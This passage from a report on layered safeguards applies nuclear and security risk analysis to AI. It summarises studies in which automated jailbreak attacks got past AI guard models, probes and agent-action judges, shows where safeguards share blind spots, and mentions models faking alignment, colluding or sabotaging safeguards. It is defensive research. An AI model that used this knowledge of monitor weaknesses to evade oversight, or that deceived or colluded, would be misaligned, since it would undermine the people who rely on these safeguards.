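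The NRC has the better argument about what to investigate. A plant can almost always find some difference between the part that broke and its neighbours, so if any such difference were enough to rule out a shared cause, analysts would find hardly any. But defining the lapse broadly does not make α₂ a good measure of it, because the definition only determines whether the analyst uses the higher figure, and that figure comes from failures with many other causes. Showing a range, as the industry suggests, would at least reveal when the verdict depends on that number.

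### A known way past detector A

In the running example, suppose attackers learn a method that always gets past A and use it in all 100 attempts a year. The result depends on what the method does to B and C, which is again uncertain.

| Effect on the other layers | Calculation | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| B and C each still miss 10% | 100 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 |
| B misses 42.4%, C still misses 10% | 100 × 1 × 0.424 × 0.1 | 4.24 |
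| B misses 42.4%, C misses 22.86% | 100 × 1 × 0.424 × 0.2286 | 9.69 |

The first row shows the estimate an analyst gets by removing A from the calculation. This estimate still gives B full credit, based on a test in which few or no attempts used the method, so it is less cautious than it may look at ten times the baseline of 0.1.

The 42.4% comes from the earlier example with easy and hard attempts, where B missed that share of what A missed. It would apply here if the new method produces attempts much like those A already tended to miss. C's rate of 22.86% is the value for moderate dependence in the nuclear method for human error. C might do worse than usual because the payments arrive with A's approval, or because there are more of them. Neither figure was measured on a real bypass, and both could be higher. If the new method also beat B and C completely, all 100 attempts would succeed.

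So the loss of A's credit accounts for only a tenfold increase in successes, and the weakening of B and C for nearly another tenfold. An owner with one day to investigate a bypass of A might learn more by trying the method on B and C than by measuring exactly how well it works on A.

The harm also depends on how long the bypass stays open. The NRC's process accounts for a fault's duration, and Bäckström and colleagues note that the estimate is more precise if analysts know when the component stopped working, not just when someone found out. If the method in the second row stays open for three months, it adds (4.24 − 0.1) × 0.25, or about one successful attempt. Counting only the week between discovery and repair would give 0.08. An owner often can't tell when attackers first learned of a method, and may have to count from the day it became possible.

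### How much credit to leave

The simplest rule is to give A no credit until its owner has fixed it and testers have retested it. Less strict rules let A keep some credit, either against attackers who could not use the bypass or for the time and warning that A still provides.

Suppose 90 of the 100 attempts a year come from opportunists and 10 from skilled attackers, and only the skilled attackers can use the method. B and C each miss 10% of all attempts. In the last row, the method takes so long that skilled attackers make only five attempts a year.

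| Rule for A | Calculation | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No credit | 100 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 |
| Credit against opportunists only | 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Credit against opportunists, and for delay | 90 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.01 | 0.14 |

If B misses 42.4% of the attempts that use the method, the last three rules give 4.24, 0.51 and 0.30.

Giving A no credit avoids the need to estimate who knows the method. The owner should still leave A running, since it still stops people who do not know the method. But the rule may penalize the owners who look hardest for weaknesses. A detector that skilled testers have examined for a month will probably lose its credit, while one that nobody has examined keeps it. An analyst can reduce this unfairness by withholding full credit against skilled attackers from any control that skilled testers have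 not tried to beat.

Giving the control credit only against opportunists describes the present risk more accurately, provided there is good reason to think they cannot use the method. That reason may disappear in a day if someone publishes instructions or sells a tool, and the calculated rate would then jump from 0.19 to 1. An owner who relies on this rule should decide in advance which events would end the credit, and have someone watch for them.

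A control deserves credit for delay only if something useful happens in the time gained. Independent testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. A thirty-minute rating is valuable if guards arrive in ten minutes, but not if the building is empty until Monday. In the table, delay helps because it reduces the number of attempts, which it would not do if skilled attackers could prepare many at once.

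Credit for detection raises a similar difficulty. Suppose A lets a payment through but records something odd, and staff who read the record can reverse the payment in three cases out of ten. That recall rate gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.4, far below the factor of ten that layer of protection analysis requires. The credit also belongs to the staff and the recall procedure as much as to A. The analyst should treat the staff and procedure as a separate control, with its own tests, and check that C is not the person expected to read the records.

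A sensible default is to give A no credit against any attacker who could plausibly have the method. The owner can argue for an exception with evidence about the attackers or the response.

### Pass or fail under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria apply a formal version of the rule that depends on the attacker. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, contributed to the handbook. A laboratory evaluates a product, partly by looking for weaknesses and trying to exploit them, and a national certification body oversees the result.

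Vulnerability analysis has five levels. At the lowest, evaluators mainly search public sources for known weaknesses, while at higher levels they study the product's design in a structured way. At each level, the product must resist a specified kind of attacker. Evaluators grade a method of attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. These criteria largely match cost and access in the table of questions above.

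A product fails if an attacker of the named strength could bypass it. If only a stronger attacker could, evaluators call the bypass a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, requires evaluators to report a residual vulnerability only if exploiting it takes an attacker one grade above the level under test. The table applies these rules to a product with a single bypass that requires an attacker of Moderate strength.

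| Level of analysis | Attacker the product must resist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | Pass, and the evaluator need not report the bypass |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | Pass, with the bypass reported as residual |
| 4 | Moderate | Fail |
| 5 | High | Fail |

The product is the same in every row. A buyer who knows only that it passed cannot tell whether evaluators found no bypass or found one they considered too difficult for the attacker in question.

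A product fails the evaluation if one usable attack method defeats it, even if it blocks 10,000 other attacks. The ND iTC, a technical group that writes Common Criteria requirements for network devices, sets a stricter rule under which the whole evaluation fails unless evaluators successfully complete every required activity. In rare cases they may change or omit an activity, but only if the certification body agrees.

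A pass-or-fail verdict suits repeatable attack methods, because once attackers know one that works, resisting other attacks doesn't protect the product. But a pass, like an IEC 62443 security level, doesn't give an analyst a probability to use in a calculation, and two products that each passed at level 3 may share a weakness that neither laboratory found. Evaluators also use judgement to grade attackers. If they grade a method as Moderate and someone later turns it into a tool that anyone can run, the evidence for a pass at level 3 no longer holds.

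Because evidence ages, if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final evaluation report, CSEC advises evaluators to search the public databases again and consider anything new that applies. They should also look at components outside the product's official boundary if customers receive them in the same package and can't easily replace them. Otherwise a developer could draw the boundary to exclude a weak component.

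Under the Common Criteria, each national body decides what happens when evaluators find a problem. The evaluation may continue once the developer has fixed it, or it may end and the developer has to resubmit the repaired product, but neither course automatically restores the pass.

### What a fix must show before credit returns

After an attempt to fix a bypass, passing the original test again is weak evidence that the fix worked, because A also passed that test while the bypass existed. Rerunning the test is still worthwhile because the fix may have damaged something that used to work.

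Trying the demonstrated bypass again is only slightly better, because the developer knows what the testers will try and a patch that blocks only that example will pass. Testers need new variants that the developer has not seen. Suppose a narrow patch would block 20% of such variants and a thorough repair would block 90%. The chance of blocking five out of five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, for the narrow patch and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the thorough repair. That result is therefore more than 1,800 times as likely with the thorough repair. Both would block the original example, so retesting it cannot distinguish them.

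Testing five variants is enough to rule out a narrow patch, but restoring A's factor of ten takes 29 variants without a miss, by the rule for clean runs. The 29 must be drawn fairly from the ways attackers might use the method, because 29 small changes to one example provide little more evidence than a single variant.

The NRC also expects plants to correct the underlying process. In one of its examples, an emergency procedure is missing a page. Replacing the page fixes only that copy, so the NRC would expect the plant to review how it controls its procedures and to audit a sample of them for missing pages and other kinds of error. If A ignored small payments because the testers never included any, the equivalent is to find out how the testers chose their cases and look for other categories they left out. The search should also cover B, since the same people may have tested it.

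Once A blocks the method again, attempts that use it no longer reach B and C, so testing the whole system would not show whether those layers can stop them. Testers have to switch A off or send the attempts directly to B and C. Otherwise, the owner may restore full credit to all three layers while B still misses 42.4% of such attempts. The next person to get past A would then face a much weaker second layer than the owner assumed.

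A may have other bypasses besides the known one. The Common Criteria handbook treats the search for weaknesses as a loop, because attempts to exploit one often lead evaluators to another. The time needed to find the next bypass is therefore useful evidence. If testers found the original bypass in two days and a new one within two days of each repair, the repairs have not made A noticeably harder to beat. If the next search takes two months, the repairs have probably made A harder to beat.

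A short search that finds no bypass in a repaired detector cannot support much confidence against attackers who will search for longer. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record gives a rough estimate. Suppose skilled testers search for 10 days and find nothing, and equally skilled attackers will search for 90 days. If nothing else is known about how quickly people find bypasses, the chance that the attackers also fail is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The formula assumes that discoveries come at a constant rate. The true chance could be higher, because easy methods tend to turn up first, or lower, because attackers learn from each other.

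The owner also has to install the fix everywhere, since the old method still works on any computer that lacks it.

Credit can return in stages as this evidence comes in. If the fix is in place everywhere and blocks 29 new variants, A could reasonably regain its factor of ten against opportunists who copy the published method. Credit against skilled attackers should wait until testers who know how the fix works have tried to get round it, with at least as much time and access as those attackers are likely to have.

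## Measured overlap between AI safeguards

The example in which B misses 42.4% of the attempts that A misses used an invented mix of easy and hard attempts. In 2026, researchers measured this kind of overlap in working safeguards around AI systems. Some of these safeguards screen what people ask a language model and what it answers. Others control which commands an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer, may run.

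If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same cases, and their misses have a correlation of φ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the ordinary product, and the second is the covariance from the models of shared difficulty, written in terms of φ. If A and B each miss 10% of attempts and C is independent, the formula gives these results.

| φ between A and B | Both miss | B's risk reduction factor after A | Successes a year |
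|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.36 | 4.24% | 2.4 | 0.424 |
| 0.62 | 6.6% | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Even a φ of 0.1 nearly halves B's factor, and the reduction is larger for more reliable detectors. If A and B each missed 1% of attempts, a φ of 0.1 would reduce B's factor from 100 to about 9.

### Seven safeguards around one model

The formula needs results for both layers on the same inputs, but testers often attack each safeguard separately. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) therefore distinguish three questions: whether an attacker who works on each layer alone can get the same harmful requests past all of them, whether the layers fail on the same input, and what gets past the assembled stack.

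The researchers tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open model from 2023, and later repeated the study with Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses far more readily. They used an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard separately to seek harmful answers to 100 requests, and ran it three times with different random seeds. They then did the same with a second type of automated attack. Another language model graded the answers. The table shows the share of 300 attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer.

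| Safeguard | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate AI classifier checks the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | The model answers several altered copies of the request, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that is improbable as ordinary language | 72% | 24% |
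| Middle-layer probe | A classifier reads the model's internal activity | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual fragments of text | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | As above, at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | An added instruction encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the first attack. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and only the guard model stopped most attempts.

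### Layers attacked one at a time

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard and calculated φ for all 21 pairs. The 15 pairs without the guard model had φ values between 0.49 and 0.65. In the running example, a φ in that range would leave B with a factor of less than 2.

But some requests are easier to get through than others whatever the defence. To see how much agreement this alone produces, the researchers compared runs of the first attack on the undefended model. The average agreement between these runs was φ = 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards were above that level and ten were below. The largest excess was 0.026, while the three comparisons between undefended runs differed from one another by as much as 0.094. So no pair of safeguards showed clearly more agreement than two runs of the same attack with no defence.

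The difficulty of the requests explains most of this agreement. Once the researchers allowed for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ of the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A second method, which estimates how much correlation difficulty alone would produce, put difficulty's share at 83%. By the first method, however, the share was 48% under the second attack and only 34% on Llama-2.

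An owner still can't treat the safeguards as independent and multiply their miss rates to get a combined rate. The comparison with undefended runs shows only that the researchers could not attribute the overlap to any particular pairing of methods.

It also provides little evidence about safeguards that work. Comparing two filters that block nothing amounts to attacking the undefended model twice, so φ should be close to 0.62.

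The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110, but a low φ does not show that two layers fail almost independently when their miss rates are very different. If one layer misses 3% of requests and another misses 72%, φ cannot exceed about 0.11, even if the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. The guard model and the likelihood filter had a φ of 0.110, about the maximum, so the filter added almost nothing behind the guard. Using a correlation to decide how much credit a layer deserves therefore requires both layers' miss rates.

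Grading errors do not seem to have caused the main result. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with the grader's 402. When these labels replaced the grader's, the correlation between undefended runs fell slightly, to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs had a higher one. But the sample deliberately included the hardest answers to grade, and the check is limited because the only annotator was also an author.

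The comparison failed on Llama-2 because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests without any safeguard, so φ shifted a great deal when the outcomes of a few requests changed between runs. The three comparisons between undefended runs gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the researchers had only the first value. No pair of safeguards exceeded it, so the data seemed to clearly confirm the Vicuna result until the third run.

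### Layers tested on the same input

Every layer in a deployed stack receives the same request, so the formula applies to the second question. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts, 100 from the attack on each safeguard and 100 from the attack on undefended Vicuna, and tested all of them on every safeguard and on undefended Vicuna.

Some pairs now had a φ of exactly 1, including the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe. These two failed on the same prompts because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. The researchers recommend always including the undefended model in such a test, because a safeguard whose results match it exactly has had no effect.

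| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | φ with the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 |

The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator never block a prompt outright but change the answer, which is why their correlations are lower.

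Comparison with the undefended model also shows when blocking achieves nothing. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%, but its φ with the undefended model was 0.965 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. Treating its block rate as a measure of protection would give the probe a risk reduction factor of nearly 3. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts but had a φ of 0.520, so it stopped many that would have worked. Credit should depend on how much harm a safeguard prevents, which its block rate can measure poorly.

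Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test only once on each model, so they could not measure how much the correlations would vary between repeats.

### The assembled stack

For the last question, the researchers attacked the complete stack. Because the guard model provided nearly all of the protection, they also tested the other six layers without it.

Multiplying the six miss rates would predict that 14% of attempts get through. Multiplication is especially unsuitable here because each rate already includes Vicuna's own refusals, so the product counts them six times. A more careful estimate is the share of requests that got past every layer in the separate attacks, which was 47.3%. When the researchers attacked the six layers together, 57.3% of attempts succeeded.

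The strongest of the six layers, the aggregator, let through 64.7% by itself, and adding the other five lowered that by about seven percentage points. The undefended model let through 74%, so the six layers together reduced risk by a factor of about 1.3. The researchers also tested four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

The gap between the predicted 47.3% and the observed 57.3% is too large to be explained by sampling error. The result for Llama-2 was also higher than predicted, at 6.3% rather than 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that estimates based on testing each layer separately overstate the protection the full stack provides, and they attribute this to interactions between the layers.

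Randomness in the attack could explain much of the gap between predicted and measured success rates, even if the safeguards don't interact. Suppose two safeguards do nothing. Separate attacks on each would succeed 74% of the time, and their successes would correlate at about 0.62, as they did for the undefended model. By the formula, both attacks would succeed on about 67% of requests, so an analyst would predict that rate for the pair. An attack on the assembled pair would actually succeed 74% of the time. This seven-point gap is about the size of the gaps measured for the four pairs, which ranged from 6.7 to 8.7 points. The advice to test the whole stack stands, but the experiment is weak evidence that assembling layers makes them worse.

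With the guard model included, 2.3% of attempts on Vicuna got past all seven layers, compared with 3% that got past the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On Llama-2, none of 300 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the rule for clean runs would support a miss rate below 1%, but they weren't, because each of the same 100 requests was tried three times. Llama-2 also resisted 85% of attempts with no safeguards, so most of the 300 probably didn't test the safeguards.

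The full stack also made Vicuna nearly useless. It refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while the undefended model refused 8. When the layers were tested separately, at least one layer refused only 60 of the 100. The full stack refused a further 23 that no single layer had refused, which is clearer evidence that the layers interact than the attack results are. On another set of harmless requests, the full stack refused 398 of 400. Few owners would keep such a stack running, and a layer should get no credit if staff switch it off.

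### The guard model and the second attack

The guard model's 3% miss rate would easily qualify it as an independent protection layer, but its 19% miss rate under the second attack would not. The second attack tried about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the first, so extra effort cannot explain the higher miss rate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed against the undefended model. On these figures, the guard reduced successful attempts by a factor of about 25 under the first attack and barely more than 1 under the second. The comparison may be unfair to the guard, because the first attack had extra time to search against defended models and the second may have too.

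The refusal-priming prompt made no difference to the first attack but held the second to 7%, the best result of any safeguard. An owner who had tested with only the first attack would have kept the guard, which did better against it, and dropped the priming prompt as useless.

For this reason, the researchers treat strength and overlap as properties of a particular combination of stack, attacker and target model. A figure that omits any of the three does not transfer to another system. Their figures come from two small models, one set of requests and single exchanges rather than conversations. The method also works only where safeguards sometimes fail, because a layer that blocks everything leaves no misses to compare. Analysts still have no good way to measure overlap between strong safeguards.

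### Counting equivalent layers

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards for AI agents on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were harmful. One safeguard was a set of fixed rules that match patterns in the text of a command. The other four were AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which read the command and gave a verdict.

Yang expresses the overlap as a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent layers each have a miss rate of g, their joint miss rate is gⁿ. Solving for n gives

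n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

where the geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. Two independent layers give n = 2. Two layers with equal miss rates that miss exactly the same cases give n = 1. For A and B in the example with easy and hard attempts, which each miss 10% and jointly miss 4.24%, n is about 1.37.

Two of Yang's judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%, almost the same rate as A and B. If they were independent, they would both have missed 1.1%. They actually missed 29 together, or 5.2%, so

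n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.32

The second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed, a risk reduction factor of 2.

Yang got a very different result by pairing one of these judges with the rules. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than the judge did, but the two together missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%. Multiplying their separate miss rates predicts 1.4%, and n is 2.06. The less accurate control was the more valuable second layer, as with detector F in the earlier example.

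If the miss rates differ, n can exceed 1 even when the weaker layer adds nothing. For judges that miss 1.4% and 10.5%, n would be 1.31 even with complete overlap. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside each result.

The safeguards can also return "review", which passes the decision to a person. Yang scored this result both ways, as a miss and as a catch.

| Stack | Floor, with "review" as a miss | Equivalent layers, with "review" as a miss | Equivalent layers, with "review" as a catch |
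|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.02–1.17 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.21–1.57 |
| Three judges from one company | 1.13 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| All four judges | 1.13 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.01–1.09 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.80–2.13 |
| Rules and all four judges | 1.14 | 2.77 | 2.25 |

When "review" is scored as a miss, all four judges missed the same 19 harmful actions. If the judges had the same individual miss rates but erred independently, the expected number of actions missed by all four would be far less than one. The bottom row is uncertain because only two actions got past all five safeguards.

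The scoring rule matters most for judges that often defer to a person. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if its 47 "review" verdicts counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Changing the rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions. In the running example, counting "review" as a catch means the figure for A or B already assumes that reviewer C catches every harmful action sent for review. An analyst who then multiplies by C's own factor counts C twice.

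Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and each of its pairings with the other judges provided between 1.26 and 1.43 equivalent layers, much like pairs from a single company.

The count measures overlap, not strength. Two independent detectors that each miss 90% of attempts count as two full layers, although together they let through 81%. The rules in Yang's study show the same limit. They missed 53% of 87 harmful actions, most of which involved cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds, areas the standard rules do not cover. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but the judges had already caught all of those actions, so the combined protection did not improve.

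### How far the rule layer's result can be trusted

Yang detected no overlap between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they were independent. With only seven joint misses in the example above, the 95% interval for n runs from 1.72 to 2.48, which corresponds to a joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. In the running example, the second layer would do better than independence predicts at the low end of that range and provide less than half its expected factor at the high end.

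Before the final analysis, Yang set two tests for the rule pairs. A pair passed the first if a miss by one layer changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. None of the four pairs passed. The second test required only a φ between −0.3 and 0.3. All four passed, but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together, so Yang rejected the test as too easy.

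The harmful actions also came from the same project as the rules, which may have made the rules look better than they are. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three collections. When Yang tested RedCode-Exec, a collection from another team, the rules missed 431 of 558 harmful pieces of code, or 77%, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 in the original collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairing the rules with a judge was still better than pairing two judges, but the scores were far too low to justify full credit for both layers.

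This study tested the safeguards on a fixed list of actions, with nobody trying to defeat them. An attacker would look for the few actions that get past both the rules and the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model shows how much a miss rate can change when the attack changes, and a second type of attack could change n just as much.

The judges also change. While Yang was collecting results, the supplier answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different version of the model from the one requested, and in 36 of those only the record of which model had replied showed the change. For another judge, the version in the main test missed 95 harmful actions and an older version missed 21, though Yang collected the two sets of verdicts under somewhat different conditions. The miss rates shifted with these changes, but the pattern of overlap persisted. A plant engineer would call this a failure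 of management of change, one of the seven attributes of a protection layer.

Yang compares the judges with a study of a seven-layer stack that found correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 in 15 pairs of safeguards. That study is an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, with the same preprint number but a different title and two more authors, so it is not a third independent measurement. In the current version, Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that an earlier version had reused random seeds across safeguards, which made the attack repeat the same search wherever a safeguard did nothing. Yang also took the limit of 0.3 for the second independence test from the old figures, but the revision does not affect the conclusion about the rules because Yang rejected that test anyway.

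### Wrong answers that language models share

Evidence from outside security helps explain why several AI judges add so little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, tested with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the wrong options. On another set, tested with 349 models and made up mostly of ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

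Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Ghanem cites a similar finding by Goel and colleagues, who argue that it undermines the use of models to oversee other models. If the trend has continued, an owner who upgrades both A and B to better models may lower each one's miss rate but raise the share of misses they have in common.

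Two models in the study by Kim and colleagues, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. An owner who had bought a detector built on each model could not have learned from the suppliers that the second detector was nearly a copy of the first.

These percentages measure how often models agree when both are wrong, but the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong, so the percentages cannot be used directly in the formula for two layers. Two detectors that can only block or allow always give the same wrong answer when both miss. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

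Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If an owner replaced a human reviewer such as C with a language model, the model could approve harmful payments in the same way.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how such agreement can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. On questions they got wrong, models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In a chain of detectors, one alarm is enough, so the majority cannot overrule a detector that correctly raises one.

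AI models also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation stayed about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

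### Weaknesses that alignment methods may share

The safeguards described so far all act on a finished model. Developers also try to make the model itself safe through training and design, which is known as alignment, and some count several alignment methods as layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether seven such methods would fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai argue from the literature, report no measurements, and call their work exploratory.

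The seven conditions they consider are:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety
- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models carry over their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways

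The table counts how many of these conditions could defeat each method, according to the summary table in their paper.

| Method | How it works | Could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
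| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts in the model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AIs, and a new AI learns from the result | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

Dung and Mai find that the first three methods, which are the cheapest to add to current training, share almost all their weaknesses. All five conditions that could defeat learning from human feedback could also defeat the other two, so combining the three would give little protection if one of those conditions arose. Developers are least likely to pay for iterated amplification and Scientist AI, the two methods with the fewest weaknesses apart from cost.

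Identifying the weaknesses that safeguards share corresponds to the step in nuclear risk analysis of deciding which components belong in one common-cause group. The next step, estimating how often a shared cause occurs and how many components it disables, would need failure records that do not exist. Two methods that share five weaknesses might rarely fail together if the conditions that trigger them are unlikely, while a single shared weakness could defeat both if its condition is nearly certain to arise.

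Some entries are also debatable given the paper's own text. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Another analyst could reasonably fill in the table differently, and changing a few entries would alter which methods seem to complement each other.

Dung and Mai's most useful suggestion is to look for pairs of safeguards with different weaknesses. They propose combining debate with representation engineering. According to their table, the only condition that could defeat both is dangerous generalisation from safety training, which threatens every method except Scientist AI. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice and whether developers can combine it with current training.

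## How AI developers and regulators count safeguards

Researchers have only begun to measure how AI safeguards overlap, but developers already have to decide whether their safeguards are good enough for them to train or release a model. They decide this using frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous abilities a model might have and the protection each one requires. METR, a research organisation, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

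Most frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. In a report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that its members mostly take this approach because nobody can estimate future risks reliably, although thresholds for risk itself would be more direct. Anthropic's cyber threshold, for example, is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. The Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what counts as significant.

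A capability threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards but not how much they must reduce the risk. The engineers who protected the feed drum described earlier had a target of one burst in 10,000 years, so they could work out the risk reduction factor they needed. A developer without a target frequency can't do that calculation.

### OpenAI's standard of sufficiency

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets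 no limit on the probability of such harm.

For each way the harm could occur, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a method of measuring how well each one works, and a threshold each must reach. The framework does not include these thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and may do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.

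OpenAI's framework does not require layered safeguards against misuse. The company must make at least one of three claims about every plausible known route to harm: that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If OpenAI relies on two claims, the framework does not require it to show that they would fail independently. For its own computer security, the company requires defence in depth, with "overlapping and complementary" controls, but again sets no test of independence.

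OpenAI's framework comes closest to addressing safeguards that fail together when it discusses models that might sabotage their safeguards or collude with the models that oversee them. If OpenAI finds such a tendency in a model at the High or Critical level, its argument that the safeguards are sufficient must hold despite that tendency.

The 2025 version also changed how OpenAI tests safeguards. The company used to rerun its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now calls flawed. It now assesses each safeguard more fully. This is probably an improvement, because capability questions are a poor substitute for real attacks. But the old method tested all the safeguards together, and separate assessments can't show whether two of them miss the same attacks.

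If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check that evidence and review whether its protection is still sufficient. The safeguard keeps its credit in the meantime, and OpenAI's framework sets no deadline. OpenAI may also relax its requirements, even if its own model has not changed, when a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that blocking an attacker achieves little if the attacker can get help from another company's model.

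ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the standard as too vague, because sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement at any level of danger and readers learn very little about this one from it. This complaint is hard to answer, since no test result could, by itself, show that OpenAI had failed to meet the standard. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the assumption that ordinary defence in depth will be enough at the High level and probably at the Critical level too. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

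### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework address the same questions. Both companies revise these documents often, and the table compares the 2025 versions. Anthropic's column describes the company's standard for releasing models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
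|---|---|---|---|
| What is sufficient | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Testing shows that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | A governance body in the company finds the safety case adequate |
| Maximum failure rate | None | None | None |
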